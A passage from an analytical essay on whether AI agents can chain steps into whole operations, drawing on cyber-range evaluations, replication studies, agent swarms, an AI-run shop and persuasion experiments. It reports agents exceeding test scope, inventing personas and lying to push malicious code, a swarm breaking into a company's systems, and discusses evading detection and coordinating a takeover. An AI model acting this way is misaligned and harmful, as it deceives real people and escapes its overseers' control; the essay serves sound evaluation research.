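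Retries also weaken the kind of evidence that Yudkowsky's first complaint relies on. Getting 20 difficult steps right on the first attempt is a sign of general ability, so it should raise one's estimate of how well the agent will do on the steps that nobody can check. If the agent passes the same 20 checks after hundreds of failures, the results are just as good, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will do when it has only one try.

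## Coordination and timing: success on parts and on wholes

The probabilities in the 25-step plan were invented, but evaluators have now measured some real ones. They test a model on single tasks and then on longer scenarios that combine such tasks. The model usually does worse on the scenarios, and the *integration gap* is this difference in performance.

Some of the gap is arithmetic. A cook who gets nine dishes in ten right will get all five courses of a dinner right only 59 per cent of the time. But a dinner can also go wrong when the cook knows every recipe, because two dishes need the oven at once or the sauce is cold by the time the fish is ready. Let $q_i$ be an agent's chance of completing step $i$ when somebody else has done all the earlier steps properly. We can then write its chance of completing all $n$ steps alone as

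$$P_{\text{whole}} = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n - J,$$

where $J$ is the cost of joining the steps. If the agent does each step as well in the middle of its own project as it does in isolation, $J$ is zero. It can even be negative, since something the agent learns at step 3 may make step 7 easier.

Better checks and more retries raise the product but have much less effect on $J$, which the third premise assumes to be small. None of the scores below measures $J$ directly, so it has to be inferred from comparisons.

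### One model on single tasks and on scenarios

The most useful comparison comes from a single evaluator, Irregular, which gave one model both kinds of test. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports work the company did with OpenAI using three suites. FrontierCyber is the benchmark of attacks on real products. The Atomic Challenges are 22 medium- or high-difficulty tasks, each with a single objective. CyScenarioBench consists of long operations in which the model has to carry an attack from start to finish.

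GPT-5.6 Sol solved each of the 22 single tasks at least once. It averaged 98 per cent on tasks about networks, 91 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws in software, and 56 per cent on evading detection by security tools. It averaged 28 per cent on the 11 scenarios and solved seven of them at least once.

According to *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's staff start each scenario from a real incident. They work out what the attackers decided at each point and what limited them, then draw an *attack tree*, a diagram whose branches are the possible routes to the objective. Each node lists the skill it requires and what must be true before anyone can attempt it. These preconditions are the same kind of condition as the $Q$ in Hoare's rule, so the scenarios do test composition, though only in a simulated world. The staff then build a new organisation to fit the tree and keep it private, so that a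 model can't have read about it. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees whose wariness depends on their jobs.

Irregular distinguishes between tests of one skill (task-level), one branch of the tree (path-level) and the whole operation with all its possible routes (campaign-level). Irregular reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to order the tasks, choose between branches or repair their own errors. In some failures, the agent's actions no longer match the state of the system, similar to the case of the agent that carried on after a command had failed for lack of permission.

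Irregular also found that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period or quick decisions at particular moments. These correspond to coordination and timing, which the reply leaves to glue. Irregular gives no separate score for either, so we can't tell how much of the gap they explain.

The 98 and 28 per cent figures are not strictly comparable either. The single tasks aren't the steps of the scenarios, and a scenario may require skills that the single tasks don't test, such as persuading an employee. A scenario may also allow several routes to the same objective, which makes it easier than a fixed chain of steps. With only 11 scenarios, one that is far too hard can lower the average by nine points.

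### What better parts can explain

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports Irregular's September 2026 tests of a second model, Astra, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's scores differ slightly from its earlier ones, and Irregular counts ten scenarios this time, so Astra's results are best compared only with the later row for Sol.

| Model and test | Networks | Flaws in software | Evasion | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
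| GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier test | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Astra | 94% | 85% | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% |

Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that an older model, GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 80 per cent on finding flaws in software but completed no scenarios. Irregular took this as a sign that the model could not reliably chain techniques without human guidance.

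It is tempting to conclude that the models have learned to coordinate. But a simple product gives similar numbers with no cost of joining whatever. Suppose a typical scenario needs one step as hard as the evasion tasks and four as hard as the software tasks. On the later figures, Sol would complete

$$0.51 \times 0.85^4 \approx 0.27$$

of the scenarios, and Astra would complete 52 per cent. The measured scores are 27 and 59 per cent. I made this recipe up, so to speak, by looking for one that fits, and plenty of others would fit as well. What it demonstrates is that a rise from 27 to 59 per cent is compatible with better coordination, and also with an agent that coordinates exactly as before but has stopped failing at the individual steps.

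 The evasion score barely moved, which matters most where defenders are watching.

### How much the glue adds for people

Irregular has also tried to put a number on glue. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scale for how hard a scenario is for a human attacker, usually from 0 to 10. If $s_i$ is the difficulty of step $i$ and $o$ is the difficulty of planning and orchestration, the score for the whole scenario is

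$$\frac{o}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i} - (n-1)\right).$$

The logarithm combines the steps so that the hardest ones dominate, and subtracting $n-1$ means that a step of zero difficulty adds nothing. Ten steps that each score 3.0, which a newcomer to security research could manage, combine to 5.3, which calls for someone with experience. Orchestration can then add as much as two points. Irregular calls it "the glue", in a narrower sense than the word has had so far: holding the plan together, tracking what depends on what, and using a wide range of tools. Irregular counts staying hidden and deceiving people as skills within the steps.

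For example, Irregular scores a published ten-step exercise modelled on a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It gives the hardest step 3.4 and the whole exercise 5.4, of which orchestration contributes 0.84. If each point multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, as the formula suggests, orchestration makes this exercise a little over twice as hard, and the maximum orchestration score would make an operation about seven times as hard.

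For people, then, coordinating an operation adds some difficulty, but only a moderate amount. This is evidence against treating coordination as a special kind of difficulty that skill can't overcome. However, the two-point cap is only Irregular's current best estimate, in an early version of the scale, and models may not find the same things hard as people do. GPT-5.6 Sol could do single tasks of very high difficulty but was unreliable at whole operations. An experienced human attacker with the same technical skill would probably have a smaller gap between single tasks and whole operations.

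### A chain of 32 steps and a chain of seven

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks it calls *cyber ranges*. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

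In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the range in three of ten.

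Such jumps can come from small improvements. If every step has the same chance of success and a failure ends the run, an agent needs 96.3 per cent reliability per step to finish 32 steps three times in ten. It needs 98.4 per cent to finish six times in ten, and 99.7 per cent for nine in ten. An evaluator who looked only at single steps would hardly notice the difference between these agents. (Ten runs are also very few. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.)

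The steps were not equally hard, though. With a constant success rate of 96.3 per cent per step, the April model would have averaged about 18 steps per run, and its seven failed runs would have averaged about 12. The failed runs actually averaged nearly 18. The agent seems to have completed the early steps quite reliably and then met a few much harder ones, as the models did in Checkers Jumping.

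AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is stronger evidence for the same point. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes as having seven steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish it, getting stuck in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial part. The newer version finished in three of ten attempts, so it did worse on seven steps than on 32. This is a good reason to distrust any argument that infers a plan's chance of success from the number of steps alone.

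### Evidence that joining has its own cost

AISI's May results allow a second comparison of parts and wholes. The newer Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest single tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert between 8 and 12 hours, and AISI limited the model to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On The Last Ones, the model could use up to 100 million tokens but failed four times in ten. So it could work reliably for a long time on one self-contained problem, but was less reliable on a chain of steps across many machines. The Last Ones is also longer than any of the single tasks, and its length alone might explain some of the failures.

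Comparing models that score equally on parts but unequally on wholes gives better evidence, because the product is roughly constant between them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports two such cases among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single tasks but fell short on the range even of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI places below the frontier.

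We would expect this if $J$ differs between models and training that improves single tasks doesn't always reduce it. But AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than single tasks. It also says that we can't tell from where a model stalls whether it lacked the skill for that step or couldn't keep a long plan going. For example, GLM-5.2 followed Opus 4.6's path closely up to step 11 and then stopped, and either problem could be the cause.

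An evaluator could settle much of this by starting the agent at each of the 32 steps, with all the earlier work done correctly, and measuring its success at that step alone. Multiplying the results would give the product in the formula above, and $J$ would be the shortfall of the complete runs relative to that product. The experiment would take many runs, but the network for them already exists.

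### A hardened network with no planned route

The Last Ones contains vulnerabilities that its builders planted in a sequence, so they had already divided the goal into steps that fit together, and the model had to find them. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI told the models only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

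GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut another short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's July tests. A model can apparently have a small integration gap on one network and fail completely on another.

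This is the best evidence so far for the reply's first premise, at least for intrusion. The models had to work out for themselves which steps would lead to the objective. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models tested their guesses by experiment, applied what they learned from one system to others, and built or repaired tools as needed, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This also closely resembles the picture behind the second premise, in which an agent reaches a distant goal by checking one small thing after another.

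But the conditions favoured the models. A configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that most organisations have. It ran automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated what it found, and some security features were switched off because they didn't work well in the simulation. The models only had to recover one secret value, and they could tell at once when they had it.

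The absence of defenders makes the task easier and also makes its steps easier to check. On a network where nobody is watching, an agent can try an experiment on the target itself, see it fail and try another. Because the agent can check a step's effect easily and repeatedly, almost every step meets the definition of a checkable subtask. On a real network, each experiment might alert someone. Zero Energy therefore shows how well a strong agent can combine steps when it can check nearly all of them.

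AISI nevertheless regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Larger budgets, better software around the model or a person steering it could all improve the results. The range took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

In September Irregular had written that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result, because Irregular was testing individual products that their makers had hardened. Such a product may be impossible to break into, while a network of many systems offers more combinations to try.

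### Order, deadlines and simultaneity

A plan may require some steps to happen in a certain order, some before a deadline, and some at the same time as others. A cook, for example, has to make the pastry before filling it, take the fish out before it dries out, and get five hot plates to the table together.

The ranges test order thoroughly, because every later step depends on what the agent gained earlier, but they hardly test deadlines. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in its median run on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6, yet the slower model scored just as well. In a real attack, someone could fix a flaw or change a password during that extra day. Irregular's remark about quick decisions suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was weak at meeting deadlines, but developers can also increase speed with faster computers.

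The tests provide less evidence about simultaneous action than about any other demand, because one agent working alone on one network never has to strike two places at once. Many bounded attacks don't require it either, since an attacker who wants to steal data can take one machine at a time. It would matter much more for a takeover, where an early success in one place would warn everyone else. A rehearsal can show that each group is able to act at a set time, but not that all of them will do so in the real attempt, and they may not get a second one.

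### Self-replication, in parts and together

The gap between success on parts and success on wholes is sometimes the reverse of what one would expect. Researchers worry about autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there without human help. The RepliBench benchmark (Black et al., 2025) divides this ability into component tasks and tests each one.

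*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compares RepliBench with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues that used fewer but more integrated scenarios. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability to replicate and would carry over to real conditions. Both studies were rated reasonable on the first question and in need of caution on the other two. But RepliBench suggested that the models fell short of replication, while Pan and colleagues found some evidence that models could replicate. Under the review's rules, two weak, conflicting results make the evidence "speculative".

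The integrated scenarios gave the less pessimistic result, although the opposite would be expected if combining tasks were always harder than doing them separately. The most likely explanation is that the two studies gave the model different obstacles. A list of components can include obstacles that an integrated laboratory test leaves out, and success on that test shows little about whether the model could overcome them. Uuk and colleagues point out that neither study demonstrates sustained replication without human help through a realistic chain of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, evading detection and obtaining more computing power.

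The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so its verdict is about models much weaker than those that solved Zero Energy. The verdict is best read as a statement about the quality of the evidence. Uuk and colleagues warn that assessments like theirs may lag behind what models can do.

### Teams that fail and a swarm that didn't

Each of these tests involves a single agent. A large plan might need many agents, which would also have to agree on who does what. Irregular acknowledges that CyScenarioBench doesn't yet fully cover scenarios in which several agents work together.

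Controlled studies of agent teams have mostly been discouraging. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such teams into 14 types in three groups: flaws in the team's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of results. The reply covers the last group, since better verifiers would help. The other two are failures of coordination, and they occurred in teams whose members were all trying to cooperate on ordinary tasks.

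In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test would score them. Irregular, probably referring to the same incident, writes that a swarm of agents kept up an intrusion for several days across several security boundaries.

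The agents in the studies and those in the incident depended on each other in different ways. In a team of specialists, each member's work is necessary. Five specialists who each succeed 90 per cent of the time will complete 59 per cent of their projects, like the cook's five courses. In a swarm whose members can all attempt the same step, one success is enough. If each of $N$ agents has an independent chance $p$ at a step, the swarm completes it with probability

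$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If 700 agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. A shared board partly makes up for this by letting every agent use what any one of them discovers.

A swarm is therefore well suited to checkable steps. An agent that reads about a discovery on the board can test it before relying on it, so most of the messages can be wrong without doing much harm. When nobody can check a step, the board may only spread one agent's mistake to hundreds of others. Adding agents also doesn't help with a step that allows only one attempt, and it may hurt if one of them acts too early.

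The incident is also relevant to the LessWrong reader's doubt that a large conspiracy of careless agents could work. Hundreds of agents joined a project that nobody had given them, and it succeeded despite whatever carelessness there was. But some 500 did not join, and the agents left a record from which METR could count their messages. The project didn't need secrecy or unanimity, whereas a takeover would probably need a good deal of both.

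One incident can't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many swarms have tried something similar and failed. The controlled studies record failures, but they tested older systems. Together, the incident and the studies suggest that agents coordinate poorly when each has an indispensable role, and can coordinate well enough when they are numerous, interchangeable and able to check each other's results.

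### Whether the gap is closing

On any test that has stayed the same, the gap between success on parts and success on wholes has narrowed quickly. Successive OpenAI models completed none of the scenarios on CyScenarioBench, then 27 per cent, then 59 per cent. Two versions of Mythos Preview, reported a month apart, completed The Last Ones in three and then six of ten runs. A claim in early 2026 that models could do the parts of an intrusion but never the whole would have been proved wrong within months.

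A sceptic could reply that the gap has only moved to longer tasks. The arithmetic partly supports this. An agent that is 98 per cent reliable per step has an even chance of finishing 34 steps. At 99 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent, 693. However reliable the agent becomes, some chain will be too long for it to finish reliably, so an evaluator can always reopen the gap by building a longer range.

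An agent's failure on longer tasks is little comfort if the dangerous goal has a fixed length. If an attack takes 40 steps, an agent that can reliably complete 40 is dangerous even if it would fail at 4,000. Making the task harder may not reveal a weakness either. AISI built a harder network, Zero Energy, and the newest models showed no measurable gap there between success on the parts and on the whole. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 per cent, but that would be enough for many attackers.

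A takeover has no final state, so it has no fixed length. If the gap between success on subtasks and success on the whole only moves to longer tasks as agents become more reliable, it never quite disappears for a goal like this, although each improvement could let an agent keep going for longer before it fails.

The gap has also narrowed fastest on the kind of sequence that tests can represent, in which each step prepares the next and nothing changes until the agent acts. Better performance on such sequences is weak evidence of how a model would handle steps that must happen at the same time, or people who notice something and respond. Zero Energy had automated defences but still no one to act on them, and neither AISI nor the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes the result to show that a model could get past a capable security team.

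## Human response as part of the plan

Suppose the makers of a navigation app discover that a quiet residential street would save drivers five minutes. They test the shortcut by sending a few cars down the street at rush hour, and on the first day it works. Then the app sends a thousand drivers there, and the street fills with traffic. The residents notice, talk to one another, and ask the council to close the street to through traffic. Meanwhile, some of them report accidents that never happened so the app will send drivers elsewhere.

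The original check was accurate, but it went out of date because drivers responded to the advice the app based on it. Rain could also have slowed the drivers down, but rain doesn't depend on the app's advice.

### Uncertainty that depends on the plan

Let $a$ be a plan and $x$ what everyone and everything else does while the plan is under way. Let $W(a,x)$ be 1 if the plan then works and 0 if it doesn't. If $x$ is like the weather, its probabilities are the same for every plan, and the chance of success is

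$$\sum_x p(x)\,W(a,x).$$

An agent can estimate $p(x)$ from old records, and the estimate doesn't get worse because the agent has started to act.

Uncertainty is *reactive* when the probabilities depend on the plan:

$$\sum_x p(x \mid a)\,W(a,x).$$

Records of the quiet street date from before the app sent anyone there, so they are a poor guide to $p(x \mid a)$. To estimate $p(x \mid a)$, an agent needs experience with similar plans, a good model of the people involved, or a trial of the plan itself.

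Uncertainty is *adversarial* when somebody chooses $x$ to make the plan fail. The worst-case result is $\min_x W(a,x)$, which is 0 if even one countermeasure works. This is usually too pessimistic, since real opponents see only part of a plan and may be busy or asleep. But an opponent may well look for a response that the agent thought too unlikely to prepare for, so the fact that a response was rare in the past is little reassurance.

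### People to rely on, people to avoid and people to ask

The host of the surprise party needs the guest of honour to behave as usual, anyone who might give the secret away to miss the signs, and a neighbour to lend a spare key.

The host of a surprise party can check that the guest of honour has come home at six every Friday for a year. That is good evidence that she will do so again, as long as she hears nothing about the party. If two friends make her suspicious by asking what she is doing on Friday, she may make other plans. Ordinary behaviour is easier to rely on in large groups. A shop doesn't need to know what any one customer will do if a thousand of them behave much as they did last week. A planner can treat people's habits as almost fixed if the plan doesn't affect them and they haven't heard about it.

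The people who might notice are harder to check, partly because the host doesn't know who all of them are. In an attack, some of the watchers are programs, and an attacker can practise against a copy of them (though GPT-6 Astra succeeded at only about half of Irregular's evasion tasks). An attacker may also be able to look up the human watchers' written procedures and regular hours, but these describe what the watchers do before something catches their attention. Afterwards they may stay late, ring a colleague or depart from the procedure.

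The most direct way to check whether someone will help with the plan is to ask them, but asking can't be undone. A neighbour who refuses to lend the key now knows about the party. The host could practise on a friend first, but this is only a copy check, and the friend may be more obliging than the neighbour. A neighbour who agrees can still change his mind after thinking it over or mentioning it to someone else. A helper who becomes suspicious is also a particularly dangerous watcher, because he already knows part of the plan.

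### An agent, a student and a maintainer

In July 2026 an agent that AISI was testing asked real people for help and encountered an unexpected observer. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access to download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters, as it often does to measure the most a model can do.

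In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a change containing hidden malicious code to a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent looked up the maintainers and used several invented identities to press them for approval.

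A computer science student in Texas, who was not a maintainer, posted a public warning that the change was a trap. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, who was looking for projects to contribute to. The agent denied the accusation, and so did a second user, whom the agent had also invented. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair." The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned the timing of the second user's message so that the support would look independent.

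This nearly worked on Demir. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he began to doubt his conclusion when two users contradicted him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him evaluate it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer confirmed his finding and rejected the change.

AISI found out separately on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped all the runs within about an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

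The agent had researched the maintainers, whose help it needed, but it could not have researched Demir because nobody knew he would look at the project that week. He resembles the unlisted conditions in McCarthy's qualification problem, except that he could also argue back. Once he had found the agent out, it edited its earlier contributions to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. But it was now dealing with people who had a specific reason to look closely.

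Some of the feedback the agent received was probably misleading too. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, a suspicious user tested some of the agent's code, and the agent briefly gained access to that user's isolated environment. Gaining access is normally a sign of success, but here the agent had only reached an environment set up to contain it.

### What one refusal is evidence for

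The refusal shows that people with no warning of an AI attack can stop one by following ordinary good practice. It is very weak evidence of how often they will, because if we count it as one failed attempt, it is compatible with a true success rate for such attacks anywhere from 0 to 97.5 per cent. AISI thinks that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

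The known cases are also a biased sample, since attempts that nobody notices don't get reported. AISI has looked for such attempts by scanning about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The maintainer's approval would not have achieved the agent's objective. According to SC Media, the agent had mistaken the project for part of the test because the developer's email address used a domain it had seen inside the range. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the agent would have had a clear, objective sign that its step had succeeded, even though it had chosen the wrong steps for its objective.

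AISI also cannot say when, or how fully, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and calls the evidence so far mixed. An agent that thought the scenario was fictional may have been less careful than one that believed the consequences were real. Mistakes in the instructions led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope, though in some runs agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

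In response to the incident, GitHub, which hosts the project, suspended the false accounts. AISI is restricting internet access in its ranges and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time. An agent that had learned exactly how AISI and GitHub behaved in July would therefore have out-of-date information by autumn.

### Tests against people who fight back

To measure how agents perform against a security team, an evaluator has to include one in the test. RAND, an American research organisation, reached this conclusion after its own challenges became too easy. In an earlier study, novices and technically skilled people almost never solved the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to agents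 running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than 20 dollars in total. Their supervisor needed no knowledge of security and mostly restarted stalled processes.

All of these targets were passive. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that useful tests would probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They also pointed out that testing only attack leaves out any help AI gives the defence. They expected ranges of passive systems to become too easy soon, and the results from Zero Energy later in the year support this.

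Tests with active defenders are more expensive and harder to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues note that the result depends on the defenders' skill, so a score of 40 per cent would reflect both the model and the particular team it faced. These tests are also harder to repeat. An evaluator can restore the network to its original state before every run, but a team that faces the same agent ten times will have learned something by the tenth, and finding ten equally good teams that have never seen the agent would be expensive.

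### A shop with exact accounts

Project Vend, a harmless business, shows how these problems develop over months. Anthropic began the project in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. They put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. The accounts record every sale exactly, but nobody can check in advance what a customer will ask for next.

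Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 at first and lost money. It made some mistakes without being tricked by customers, such as turning down 100 dollars for six cans of a soft drink that cost 15 dollars online and selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also let customers talk it into discounts and free goods. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99 per cent of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

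Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Weeks that ended in a loss largely disappeared. Several changes helped:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for an item.
- It had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.
- It could collect payment before ordering.
- A separate agent took over custom clothing and other branded goods, which left Claudius to sell food and drink.

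Most of these changes gave Claudius better checks. Payment in advance is the most relevant to the reply, because it replaces an uncheckable condition (the customer will pay later) with a checkable one (the money has arrived). A planner can often redesign a step this way to depend less on people's good faith, which counts in favour of the fourth premise.

The changes aimed at the customers worked less well. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager to stop it being too generous. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the manager tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts, largely because they had found other tricks. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole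 section of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee was the new chief executive.

In November 2025, journalists at the Wall Street Journal became Claudius's customers. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", according to the newspaper's article in To Vima. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the shop lost more than 1,000 dollars in three weeks and that both Claudius and its manager accepted a forged board resolution. The shop's accounts were presumably as exact in the newsroom as in the office, but its new customers wanted to see it fail.

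This evidence has two weaknesses. Claudius could have checked whether a vote or a board resolution was real, and a stronger model might have done so. Anthropic also suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. A hostile agent might be less eager to please the people it deals with, though one that runs on a similar model may be just as eager.

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of businesses open to the public, with mixed results. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop with two human employees, managed by an agent that received 100,000 dollars and a credit card. By September the shop had few customers and was losing money, according to a report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI-run café in Stockholm was doing good business after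 two weeks, if the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is right. The café's early customers may have come out of curiosity, and many shops with human managers also lose money in their first months.

### AI persuaders against champions

The best evidence that agents can handle people comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint from AISI and universities including Oxford, reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI trying to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner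 they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the positions and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. A coaching tool later let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

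| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI was more persuasive than every group of people. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to people, depending on the group.

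In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Their conversations raised the average donation by 6.6 pence relative to the control group, while the AI's raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater wrote about 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Groups that made more factual claims per conversation were more persuasive, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a partner's claims were false.

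These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can't influence people. They are consistent with Demir's refusal to back down, because he had a single claim about a piece of code and could check it by running the code. Someone who hears 37 claims about housing policy in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them. The ease of checking software supports the reply's second premise, but it also helps the people on the other side. Persuasion should be much more powerful when the target has no code to run, for example when someone asks an official to wait another day before acting.

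The experiments also did not test persuasion against defenders. The participants were volunteers with little at stake, and they had no colleague or public forum to consult during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuasion may work differently between people who know each other, or when the consequences are larger than a £1 donation.

### Forecasting people while acting on them

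An AI has also won a seasonal forecasting cup on Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events. Many events depend on what governments, companies and voters decide, so this is some evidence against the sceptic's claim that language models lack even a rough sense of how people will behave.

A planner needs a different kind of forecast, though. In a forecasting contest, the organisers write the questions and define the possible answers. The forecasts usually don't affect the events, so the uncertainty is passive for the forecaster even when the events involve people. An agent planning an attack has to think of the possible responses itself and estimate how likely each would be if it took an action that people may never have seen before. It needs $p(x \mid a)$, the probability of response $x$ given its action $a$, and a good record of estimating $p(x)$ is only indirect evidence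 that it can estimate $p(x \mid a)$.

Acting on forecasts also makes their errors worse, because an agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimate tends to choose the one it has overestimated most. Suppose an agent considers 20 plans, each with a true 20 per cent chance of success, and its independent estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Even though the estimates have no bias, the plan that looks best will appear, on average, to have about a 39 per cent chance.

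Good forecasting would still help an attacker, even without exact predictions of what anyone will do. An agent that knows its plan has a 20 per cent chance of success can wait for a better opportunity, while a badly calibrated one goes ahead. An agent that forecasts well can also choose plans that depend on people's habits over plans that depend on favours.

### When one report is enough

The ability to persuade individuals and forecast events isn't enough to predict how an organised group will respond, because its members share what they know. Suppose 50 people see a suspicious message, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of recognising it for what it is. Nearly all of them will miss it, but the chance that at least one recognises it is 64 per cent. If that person can warn the others, the group's response depends on its most suspicious member, whereas the experiments on persuasion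 measure the average effect.

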